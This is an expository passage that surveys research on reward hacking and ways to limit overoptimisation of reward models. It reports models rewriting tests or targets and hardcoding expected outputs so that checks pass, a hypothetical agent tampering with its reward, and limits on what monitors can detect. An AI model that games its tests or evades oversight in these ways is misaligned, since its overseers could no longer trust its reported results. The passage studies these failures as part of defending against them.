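A reward model can fail badly outside its training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, the candidate it scored highest out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time, so near the top of its range a higher score was a sign of a wrong answer. Subtracting a penalty from such a score does not give a lower bound on true quality, because the penalty is smaller than the error. Pessimistic value iteration would require a much larger penalty here, so large that the choice would depend mostly on how typical each answer is.

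Dropping the reward is a different strategy from being pessimistic about it. It picks the most ordinary of 512 candidates, which is more conservative than imitation, which would still produce unusual answers at their normal rate. This resembles Carey's result that imitation has the best guarantee when the proxy's errors have no limit in either direction. It worked on these tests, presumably because ordinary answers were right more often than strange ones. On a problem where nearly every ordinary answer is wrong, it would discard the rare correct answer, and drawing more samples would make this more likely.

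### Does the chi-squared method reject slightly unusual answers?

Yu and colleagues argue that their penalty is better targeted than the chi-squared penalty, which they call "overly conservative in practice". They say the chi-squared penalty keeps better responses from being selected even when they are only slightly unusual, because it penalizes all unfamiliar responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

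The chi-squared penalty limits how much the system can favor high-scoring responses, regardless of their content or how unusual they are. Two responses with the same score get the same multiplier, even if one is a thousand times rarer than the other. A conservative bound on the reward, by contrast, lowers a response's score for being unusual.

The paper's evidence is a chart of GSM8K accuracy for N from 1 to 512, in which accuracy holds up better with caution than with the chi-squared method and several others. The comparison covers one test, one language model and one reward model, and the paper does not report how it set β, which Huang and colleagues found important to tune. Combining caution with the chi-squared penalty gave results about as stable as caution alone.

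The chart also measures only accuracy. To support the claim about slightly unusual answers, the researchers would have to find correct answers of this kind that caution selected and the chi-squared method rejected. Their other results suggest a different explanation for caution's higher accuracy. If picking the most typical answer already beats the reward model at its best N, caution probably does better on GSM8K because it rejects unusual answers more firmly than the chi-squared method does. That makes caution a good method for GSM8K, but its higher accuracy there is weak evidence that it allows more novelty.

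### Whether prediction error detects badness or rarity

The predictor trains without information about which answers are correct, so by design its error measures unfamiliarity. The error could still help identify bad answers if the reward model makes mistakes mostly on unfamiliar features.

Some of the evidence supports this. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, keeping the same weighting, the benefit largely disappeared. Accuracy at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. The kind of unfamiliarity therefore matters, and the relevant kind is measured with the reward model's own features.

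Other evidence suggests that the penalty works partly by catching bad formatting. The GSM8K prompt told the language model to end with its numerical answer after a row of hash marks. The paper prints three pairs of answers to illustrate the effect of caution. In every pair, the wrong answer, which the reward model scored highly, lacks this ending, and the right answer, which the predictor rated as familiar, has it. In one pair, the wrong answer ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the effect on easier problems to filtering out badly formatted answers. A missing ending is a fault, but the examples don't show whether the penalty would catch a wrong answer in the correct format or spare an excellent one in an unfamiliar style.

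The prediction error is also not a calibrated margin of uncertainty. A larger predictor matched the features more closely (a loss of about 0.13 instead of 0.24 to 0.28) but led to lower peak accuracy (about 80% instead of about 82%). Yu and colleagues explain that the larger predictor had also become too good at predicting unfamiliar responses. The penalty therefore depends on the limits of a particular small network, and no theorem ensures that it is at least as large as the reward model's error.

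The paper proves a theorem about a simplified model. Each response is a list of numerical features drawn from a normal distribution, and true quality is a weighted sum of the familiar features only. The reward model weights those features correctly but also gives weight to unfamiliar ones, which don't affect quality. If this spurious part of the score varies as much as the true part, best-of-N achieves on average about 71% of the best quality in the sample, at every N. Caution's share approaches 100% as N grows.

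This model leaves out the difficulty with novel behavior because it assumes that unfamiliar features can never make a response better, so discounting them does little harm. If an unfamiliar feature were the source of a response's value, as with a new method of proof, the same penalty would count against exactly what makes the response good. The true quality of the best-of-N choice also keeps rising with N in this model, without the usual decline.

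Caution can at least treat the novel good response and the exploit differently, which KL penalties, quantilizers and the chi-squared penalty cannot. Suppose the novel good response combines familiar steps in a new order and gets a penalty of 0.2, while the exploit contains strange text and gets 0.6. Their scores are then 0.8 and 0.4, and the system correctly prefers the novel response to the careful one, which scores 0.7. But if the exploit is a conventional-looking answer with a subtle flaw and the good response uses an unfamiliar method, the penalties may be reversed, and the system would then choose the exploit.

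### Penalizing only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that applying a KL penalty to every image when training an image generator is wasteful, because only images with misleadingly high scores need one. Their method applies the penalty to the roughly 10% of images whose scores look most suspicious.

GARDO chooses which images to penalize by how much the proxy reward disagrees with two other reward models, one that rates visual appeal and one trained on human preferences. An image's uncertainty is the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the proxy, minus the average share that it beats on the other two models. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the others, its uncertainty is 0.70. An image that all three models rank near the top has an uncertainty close to zero and is not penalized, even if it is unusual and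 far from the reference.

GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy at least every 100 training steps, so the penalty does not keep pulling a better model back toward a worse one. A third component gives extra credit to above-average images that differ from others made for the same prompt.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automated test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right colors, numbers and positions. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in the training, gives an outside view of quality:

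| Training method | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the proxy reward of unrestrained training and avoided most of the damage that training caused. He et al. say it did so without reward hacking, but it lowered the HPSv3 score below the original model's, while the ordinary KL penalty raised it. GARDO also uses two of the paper's five "unseen" quality measures to flag suspicious images, so those two are not fully independent checks.

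In a counting experiment that tested novelty more directly, the researchers trained the model on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a strong KL penalty on every image raised this to 9%, a weaker penalty to 27%, no penalty to 28% and GARDO to 38%. The strong penalty clearly held back a useful new ability. But GARDO's selective penalty alone is unlikely to explain its lead over training with no penalty. Its credit for diversity is a more likely cause, although the experiment did not test that separately.

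Repeatedly updating the reference can weaken the penalty, a risk that these experiments do not measure. With an ordinary KL penalty, k rounds of training to the exact optimum at strength β, with the reference reset after each round, would produce the same policy as one round at β/k. In the four-response example, four rounds at β = 0.2 amount to one at β = 0.05, where the exploit appears 44% of the time. GARDO resets the reference long before training reaches an optimum, but it does not limit the number of resets. An exploit that also fools the two extra reward models would escape the penalty, become more common, and then enter the new reference as normal behavior.

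## The case for outside judgment: mentors, verifiers and checked updates

KL penalties, quantilizers and the chi-squared penalty treat the novel good response and the exploit alike, and a penalty on unfamiliar features separates them only if the exploit happens to look stranger. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot reveal a mistake that every judge shares. Some researchers therefore leave the decision about unfamiliar behavior to something outside the reward, rather than forbidding the behavior or trusting its score. The decision may rest with a person, a proof checker or the system's own values from before the new reward arrived.

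### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent that can ask a mentor to act in its place. The mentor can be a person or any policy the designers already trust.

The agent considers a large, possibly infinite set of world-models. Each one is a complete hypothesis about the environment, which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent starts with a probability for each world-model and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

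1. It lists the world-models from the most to the least probable, and stops when their combined probability exceeds a chosen share β.
2. For every possible policy, it calculates the expected reward in each listed world-model and notes the lowest result.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest result is highest.
4. It either follows this policy or asks the mentor to choose the next action.

In symbols, the first three steps select

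π_β = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν) ]

where M_β is the list and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in world-model ν, with later rewards counting for less.

In the four-response example, suppose the agent knows that the careful response is worth 0.7 and has four hypotheses about the two rare ones:

| Which high scores are deserved | Probability | Careful | Novel good | Exploit |
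|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the novel good response's | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only the exploit's | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With β = 0.5, the list holds only the first hypothesis, and the two rare responses tie. With β = 0.8, it also holds the second. The exploit might now be worth nothing, while the novel good response is worth 1.0 under both hypotheses, so the agent chooses the good response. With β = 0.9, the list also includes the third hypothesis, and the agent chooses the careful response. This kind of pessimism can separate good novelty from bad if the agent already has more reason to doubt the exploit than the good response, but enough pessimism rules out both.

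To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to its beliefs. It asks if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin. At β = 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.7. If the mentor would earn 1.0 in the drawn world and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15% of the time. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

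### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's. The agent keeps asking the mentor as long as it sees a real chance that the mentor would do better, and it learns from what the mentor does. As that chance disappears, the probability of asking approaches zero.

The main safety result applies to any event E that has never happened before and that a program can recognize from the history within certain limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, so E will probably never happen unless the mentor causes it first. The designers do not have to describe E or even be able to recognize it.

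The proof uses a world-model that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before E can't make this model less probable relative to the true one, because both models predict them equally well. With a large enough β, it stays in the set of models the agent considers. Any policy that causes E at the next step then has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

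If w_E is the agent's initial probability for the gloomy model, the theorem guarantees this behavior with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E

The required β can be very close to 1. If w_E is one in a million, 99% confidence requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first. This makes both the true environment and the gloomy model more probable.

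The proof does not depend on whether E is bad. For example, E could be the agent writing out a valid formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A program can recognize such a proof fairly quickly, so the theorem covers this event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not produce the proof before its mentor did. New kinds of event, good or bad, have to come from the mentor. But a fixed β blocks only events whose gloomy models have a high enough prior probability. It does not block everything new, since almost any long text is new in some trivial sense. If the agent favors simple hypotheses, the blocked events will tend to be easy to describe.

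The agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. It improves on the mentor by doing something the mentor already does, but more often. Always giving the careful response in the four-response example would be the same kind of improvement.

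Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in practice, based on an informal argument. An agent with β = 0.99 should act on any pattern that its observations make about 99% certain, and they think people overlook such patterns very often. These gains are plausible and are the main reason to prefer their agent to plain imitation, but the theorems guarantee only that the agent eventually matches the mentor.

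Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism would discourage the agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types in the rewards. One world-model equates reward with the number typed, and another equates it with the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would leave the keyboard alone, because seizing it is worth little under the second. Penalties based on counting trials don't protect against a misspecified reward in this way. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as motivation and say that reassuring arguments need more rigor than worrying ones.

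Using a mentor has one clear advantage over having a supervisor approve the agent's plans, which is that the mentor only has to be safe to imitate. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but the same person would be very unlikely to carry it out by accident.

The agent is a theoretical ideal, however. Nobody can compute its beliefs unless its set of world-models is very simple. The performance result holds in the limit of infinite time, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach that performance. The theorems also assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment, and the performance result further assumes that its guesses about the mentor's policy include the real one.

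### Proof checkers

A program that checks proofs can be used to decide whether to accept them. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. According to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), Lean translates a proof to the basic axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows. Its users build on Mathlib, which Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes as a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

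The check tests whether each step follows from the rules, regardless of how familiar the proof looks or how likely any reference policy was to write it. In the four-response example, such a checker would give the novel good response a 1 and the exploit a 0, so a pure maximizer could earn the full 1.0 without pessimism.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much difference this makes. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved it every year and that almost all of them are wrong. A judge who had only that record would have rejected this proof too. It was also about as unfamiliar as a proof can be, because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, after confirming four things:

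- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others, some of them written by outsiders in different programming languages.

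The checkers worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have influenced them. Two of the checkers also come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein ran a separate check and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On November 22, the day after the certification, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still derived the central inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Reviewers who accepted only arguments they could follow would not yet have accepted the result.

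OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 mixed checked and unchecked work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, says that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not.

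This is only weak evidence for checkers, because all three withdrawals stem from a single error, and an error placed at random would have landed among the manuscripts without code about 55% of the time. The stronger reason to trust checked proofs is that a proof relying on a wrong sign will not compile.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because a system rewarded for verified proofs would be rewarded for proving the wrong statement.

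Xena reports that of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, so Lean has not verified the main result. Having verified code is therefore an imperfect proxy for having a verified main result.

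Checking the statement can also be a lot of work. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in a library that experts maintain. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are part of the classification, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

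The checking software can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that let Lean accept a bogus proof. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days. Running several checkers written by different people is a good defense because they are less likely to share a flaw. In Afrin and Shihab's formula, this lowers the correlation between the judges' errors.

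Most tasks have no such checker. A theorem's statement fully specifies what a proof must achieve, but nobody can write an equally complete description of good medical advice, a sound business plan or a helpful conversation. Software is in between. Tests can run a program automatically, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a system with access to the tests may be able to change them. The automated scorer in the Hugging Face case had a similar gap.

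### Repairing a reward after finding the exploit

Designers who cannot verify every result may still be able to recognize certain exploits and change the reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compare several ways to do this. They built an environment where a program can easily calculate the true reward, because doing so in realistic coding work takes considerable resources and depends on judgment.

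The task is an arithmetic puzzle. For example, given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file with a blank for its answer and a second file that tests the answer, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

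Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues trained models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes used when it could not solve a puzzle. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. When it was trained on these solutions first, it hacked in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation.

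The researchers then tried several remedies on this model:

| Remedy | What the designers must be able to judge | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks from the examples first | Whether each example is correct, once | Rise to about 78%, the best result |
| Penalize detected hacks | Whether the model tampered, throughout training | Keep improving |
| Add a prompt that forbids editing the tests | No individual answers | Fall to zero with a strict prompt, about 40% with a milder one |
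| Tell the model to hack in training, then drop the instruction | No individual answers | Fall early, then partly recover |

All of these kept hacking below 20%, but only the two that used some information about the truth preserved the model's real ability. Khalifa and colleagues recommend removing hacks from the examples when a one-time check is feasible, and using penalties when it isn't. Training directly on the true reward would require checking every response for correctness, which they want to avoid.

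The penalty is easy to apply here because every hack changes something the model should have left alone, and a program can find such changes by comparing the files before and after. A detected hack earns 1 − p instead of 1, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The penalty does not depend on how unusual an answer is, so a strange but correct expression still earns the full reward. Unlike a KL penalty, it therefore separates good novelty from bad.

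But even at p = 0.75, a hack earns 0.25 and a failed honest attempt earns nothing. If hacking always works, it remains the better choice on any puzzle the model would solve honestly less than a quarter of the time. This may partly explain why larger penalties worked better. Khalifa and colleagues did not test p = 1, which would be the same as training on the true reward.

The designers also have to know what form the exploit takes. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the trained models instead wrote the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their code. Comparing files would not catch this, and Khalifa and colleagues used another language model to identify it. Models that had trained on the puzzles with the largest penalty did this in 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 38% without a penalty. So the penalty reduced an exploit it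 was not designed for, but did not eliminate it.

### Checking each update against current values

A designer may not know in advance what an exploit will look like. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) propose judging a surprising experience by what the system would become if it learned from that experience. Their method, MCVL, does not need a safe reference policy, unlike KL and chi-squared penalties.

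MCVL adds a check to ordinary reinforcement learning. The system keeps a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a Q-function, which estimates future reward. When it takes an action and receives a reward, it does the following:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it learns from the experience as usual.
2. If they are not, it makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains for a fixed number of steps on the old data, and the other trains equally long on the old data plus the new experience.
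3. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with its current reward model and Q-function, which it holds fixed.
4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, it keeps the experience. Otherwise it discards it and restarts the episode.

The score for n simulated steps is

Ĝ = Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model, s and a are the situation and the action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The sum runs from step 0 to step n − 1.

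In one test environment, an agent should push a box upward, but one cell gives an unintended 5 points each time the agent steps on it. Collecting these points repeatedly pushes the box down. When MCVL first receives the 5 points, it predicts that learning from them would lead to a policy that moves the box the wrong way. Its current reward model gives that policy a low score, so MCVL discards the experience. In a second version, collecting the points does not interfere with moving the box, and MCVL accepts them. The reward is equally surprising in both versions, but MCVL distinguishes them by whether pursuing it would interfere with the intended task.

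Opryshko and colleagues prove that when each copy's score is within ε of its true value, MCVL rejects any experience if learning from it would lower the true value by more than 2ε. The scoring errors are too small to mask a loss of that size. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects an experience that would raise the true value by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so each accepted experience could still lower the true value by up to 2ε, and nothing limits how many of these losses can accumulate.

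The guarantee also depends on an evaluator that is accurate about behavior the system has never tried. Suppose the reward model in the four-response example was not trained on either rare response and predicts 0.5 for both. When the novel good response earns 1.0, MCVL compares a copy of the system that always gives this response, which scores 0.5, with a copy that gives the careful response, which scores 0.7. It rejects the novel good response, and it would reject the exploit for the same reason. If the reward model instead predicted from the content about 0.8 for the novel good response and about 0.2 for the exploit, MCVL would accept the first and reject the second. MCVL can accept a new way of achieving something the evaluator already rates highly, but it cannot learn from the new reward alone that something else is valuable.

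### How well the check worked

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid games and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The ordinary learners exploited the reward, while MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. It also clearly beat, on the robot tasks, a policy that had stopped learning after its initial training.

Further experiments tested which parts of the method matter. Discarding every surprising reward, without using a forecast, kept the agent from reaching the best performance in the box game, because some surprises were informative. Checking the policy before and after a single training step was unreliable because, by the time one step visibly changed the behavior, the evaluator had already learned to assign the exploit a high value.

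The check was less important than the main results suggest. In one experiment, the researchers removed it and trained the agent on the predictions of a reward model frozen after the initial training. The agent still matched one trained on the true reward on five of the seven tasks, so for those five a reward model trained on clean data was enough. The check mattered where the frozen reward model contained errors. In one grid game, removing the check led to reward hacking and a sharp fall in true performance.

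The clean data is therefore essential. Without initial training, MCVL hacked as much as an ordinary learner in the box game. Getting clean data takes some outside knowledge. For the grid games, the researchers had to know what the exploit was to build a second version of each game without it. For the robots, data from random behavior was enough because it rarely triggered the faulty rewards. In a third grid game, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered, and MCVL avoided this exploit only when the researchers supplied a simulation that tracked which plants were actually watered.

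Opryshko and colleagues say the method would probably fail on *Coast Runners*. A reward model trained there would learn that hitting the blocks is good, so it would also rate circling them forever as good. They also warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. On the robot tasks, the method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

### Updating values too much or too little

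*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a dilemma for any system that guards its values in this way. It considers a hypothetical "brain-like" AI with two learning processes, one that learns how the world works and another that adjusts what the system wants so that it better predicts reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the system's desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, if the reward includes human approval, the system may learn to want approval that it gets by force.

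An obvious response is to stop or limit updates to the system's desires while it continues to learn about the world. Byrnes thinks this can help, and gives the everyday example of a person who avoids cigarettes so as not to start wanting them. MCVL similarly rejects an experience because of what that experience would lead it to pursue.

But desires that stop changing may not fit new situations. Byrnes calls this the problem of concept extrapolation and considers it the main danger of updating too little. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a set of associations that usually go together. New technology may create options that fit some of these associations well and others badly. A person can then think it over and consult their own reactions, which are the source of the concept. A system with a frozen copy of the concept has no such source to consult, and Byrnes expects some of its mistakes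 to be surprisingly blatant. A smaller problem is that the system's desires when updating stops may depend on accidents of its training. Byrnes considers both continuing and stopping the updates dangerous, and offers no solution.

Stopping all updates at a well-chosen moment works only if the system learns the right lesson first. That happened in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the gold reward rose before it fell. Byrnes doubts that it happens in general. "Don't be misleading" may be no simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading", and the system could learn not to get caught first, because it can learn that directly from other people's visible reactions.

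Byrnes finds it more promising to update only in some situations, and suggests that human compassion works this way. People learn how to feel about others mainly when others are present, and they do not unlearn it when alone, even though mistreating someone who is absent may bring no visible penalty. A designer could similarly let a reward change the system's values only where the reward is reliable, but someone would again have to know where that is.

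Some readers think the second half of the dilemma is overstated. One commenter argues that much of human morality comes from culture and reasoning rather than innate reactions, and that models such as Claude already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar cases using intuitions from their training. Byrnes anticipates part of this objection in his essay, where he says that language models handle strange scenarios well because their training text is full of science fiction, and that truly new situations will still occur. The disagreement is partly about evidence that does not exist yet, because any case researchers can test today is one people have already imagined.

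A mentor could supply the missing judgment, because the system could ask a person whenever its concepts conflicted in a new situation. Byrnes does not expect this to be enough. He argues that a useful AI will have to carry out unconventional plans on its own, because otherwise it could not compete with dangerous systems that act without restraint and without waiting for people. He also distinguishes his problem from the use of KL penalties, which restrain behavior rather than desires.

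## Can existing data separate good novelty from bad?

Human judgment is slow and expensive, and most tasks have no proof checker, so it would help if a system could tell good novel behavior from bad using only the data it already has. A short proof shows that this is impossible in the four-response example.

### Swapping the two rare responses

Suppose we swap the true rewards of the two rare responses, so that the exploit gets 1.0 and the novel good response gets 0. Each still has a reference probability of 0.001 and a proxy reward of 1.0. The information available to the system hasn't changed, so it behaves the same way as before.

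Take any rule for choosing responses, and let a be the total probability it gives to the two rare ones. The best use of the remaining probability is the careful response, which adds 0.7(1 − a). Each rare response is worth 1 in one version of the example and 0 in the other, or 0.5 on average. Across the two versions, the rule therefore averages at most

0.7(1 − a) + 0.5a = 0.7 − 0.2a

Its result in the worse version can't be higher than this average. The best possible guarantee is therefore 0.7, and only a rule that never gives either rare response achieves it. Such a rule falls 0.3 short of the best response in both versions, because one of the rare responses is always worth 1.0. A system that always found the good response in one version would always choose the exploit in the other.

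The result depends on the careful response being fairly good. If it were worth only 0.4, picking at random between the two rare responses would guarantee more, 0.5, but only if the designer knows that one of them is good. If both might be worthless, the careful response again offers the best guarantee.

### What a complete training record can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general version of the swap for language models that train on an automated checker's verdicts. They assume the checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. For any labeling of the accepted answers as correct answers or hacks, reversing all the labels leaves the checker's verdicts unchanged, so training produces the same record. The record can include every prompt, answer and verdict, and even the model's parameters and gradients.

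Therefore, no method using only this record is guaranteed to identify the hacks. If it classifies an accepted answer correctly under one labeling, it misclassifies that answer when the labels are reversed. Such a method also can't be guaranteed to make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer, because reversing the labels turns a drop in hacks into a drop in correct answers. In general, a monitor using only this record can't even detect that hacks exist, because it raises an alarm just as often when every accepted answer is correct as when some are hacks.

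This result still holds with a KL penalty. Moya and colleagues show that a penalty of strength β limits how far the share of hacks can move from its starting value, but not whether it rises or falls. The limit is also loose. If the checker accepts half of the model's answers at the start, the limit allows any share of hacks unless β is above 0.25, which is far higher than developers commonly use.

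*STAR-GRPO* (2026) similarly argues that any set of observed numerical scores could come from honest responses or from responses whose scores are all inflated by the same amount. Scoring each response again in a standard format can expose inflation that depends on the format, but not inflation that affects the original and new scores equally. Afrin and Shihab's panel of judges had the same limitation.

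These theorems are less discouraging than they may sound, because they allow any labeling. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying the hint was a hack. The theorem allows a labeling on which copied hints are correct and properly worked answers are hacks, but anyone who knows the rules can dismiss it. A language model may have learned enough from its earlier training to dismiss many such labelings in realistic tasks too, but it would then be serving as another judge, and it may share the checker's mistakes.

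Moya and colleagues say that escaping the result requires either justified assumptions about which answers are correct or audits, meaning reliable judgments of individual answers. They tested audits on the digit task, using a small model first trained on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer during training and adjusted the updates to make hacks less likely, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

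Their adjustment removes any part of the correction that would slow the rise in accepted answers. So to the extent that the correction makes hacks rarer, it must make correct answers more common. The method's guarantee assumes that the audits cover every hack the model produces. A quarter was probably enough here because the prompts all invited the same hack, so discouraging the audited copies also discouraged the others. A partial audit could easily miss a distinct exploit that appeared once in a thousand answers.

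### A lower limit on regret when coverage is poor

Huang and colleagues give a lower bound that applies to any selection algorithm. The bound depends on the target policy's coverage coefficient C and on the reward model's mean squared error ε² over responses from the reference policy.

Fix a reference policy, an algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value that the reference policy allows. Huang and colleagues prove that there is then some true reward, some reward model with an error of at most ε² and some target policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C for which

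regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

In the example, C is 1,000 for a policy that always gives the novel good response, and ε² is 0.001. Their product is 1, so the worst-case regret is at least 0.25. The swap gives a slightly higher figure, 0.3, for these scores.

The proof also relies on a rare response having two possible values. Its reward model scores everything 0, and the true reward depends on what the algorithm does. For an algorithm that mixes the example's reference policy with one rare response, that response is worth about −1 if the algorithm gives it more than about 35% of the time, so the algorithm does worse than the reference policy. If the algorithm gives it less often, the response is worth about 1, and a policy that gave it 71% of the time would do much better. In both cases, the algorithm loses at least 0.35. The reward model overrates the response in the first case and underrates it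 in the second, the combination that weakened quantilizers in Carey's analysis.

Negative rewards fall outside the range that Huang and colleagues otherwise assume, but the swap shows that a loss this large can occur without them.

The bound describes the worst case, and a particular system may do much better. Huang and colleagues also note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's faults, which would make their bounds too cautious. A designer can escape the bound with a reference policy that produces the good behavior more often, a justified assumption about which kinds of response the proxy misjudges, or a more accurate reward model. Making the reward model accurate enough is harder than it looks. Lowering the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 in the example would require reducing ε² from 0.001 to 0.00004, which means scoring the exploit within 0.2 of its true value.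 Improving accuracy on ordinary responses wouldn't help, since the proxy already scores them perfectly.

A better selection method would not help much either, because the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism already matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

### Optimism and pessimism have the same worst case

Even if the data cannot separate the two kinds of novelty, it does not follow that a system should be pessimistic about both. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare pessimism with its alternatives in a simple problem. A log holds some number of trials of each action, and the learner must choose one action without trying any more. The logged rewards are noisy but honest. The learner picks the action with the highest value of

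average logged reward + α/√n

where n is the number of trials of that action. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, with the same kind of penalty as in pessimistic value iteration. Setting α to zero gives a neutral rule, which simply picks the highest average, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favors actions with few trials.

Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule of this type, up to a limit on the size of α in either direction, has worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, which is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried action. At worst, a pessimistic rule passes over an excellent action with few trials, while an optimistic rule chooses a terrible one. Either mistake can be about as large as the uncertainty about that action.

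This is consistent with the swap argument, in which avoiding both rare responses gave the best guarantee, because that argument assumed the careful response was known to be worth 0.7. Xiao and colleagues instead consider every possible set of true rewards, including those where all the familiar actions are worthless and a barely tried one is worth 1. If some action has only one trial, as in the four-response log, their upper bound exceeds the whole range of rewards, and optimal rules guarantee nothing.

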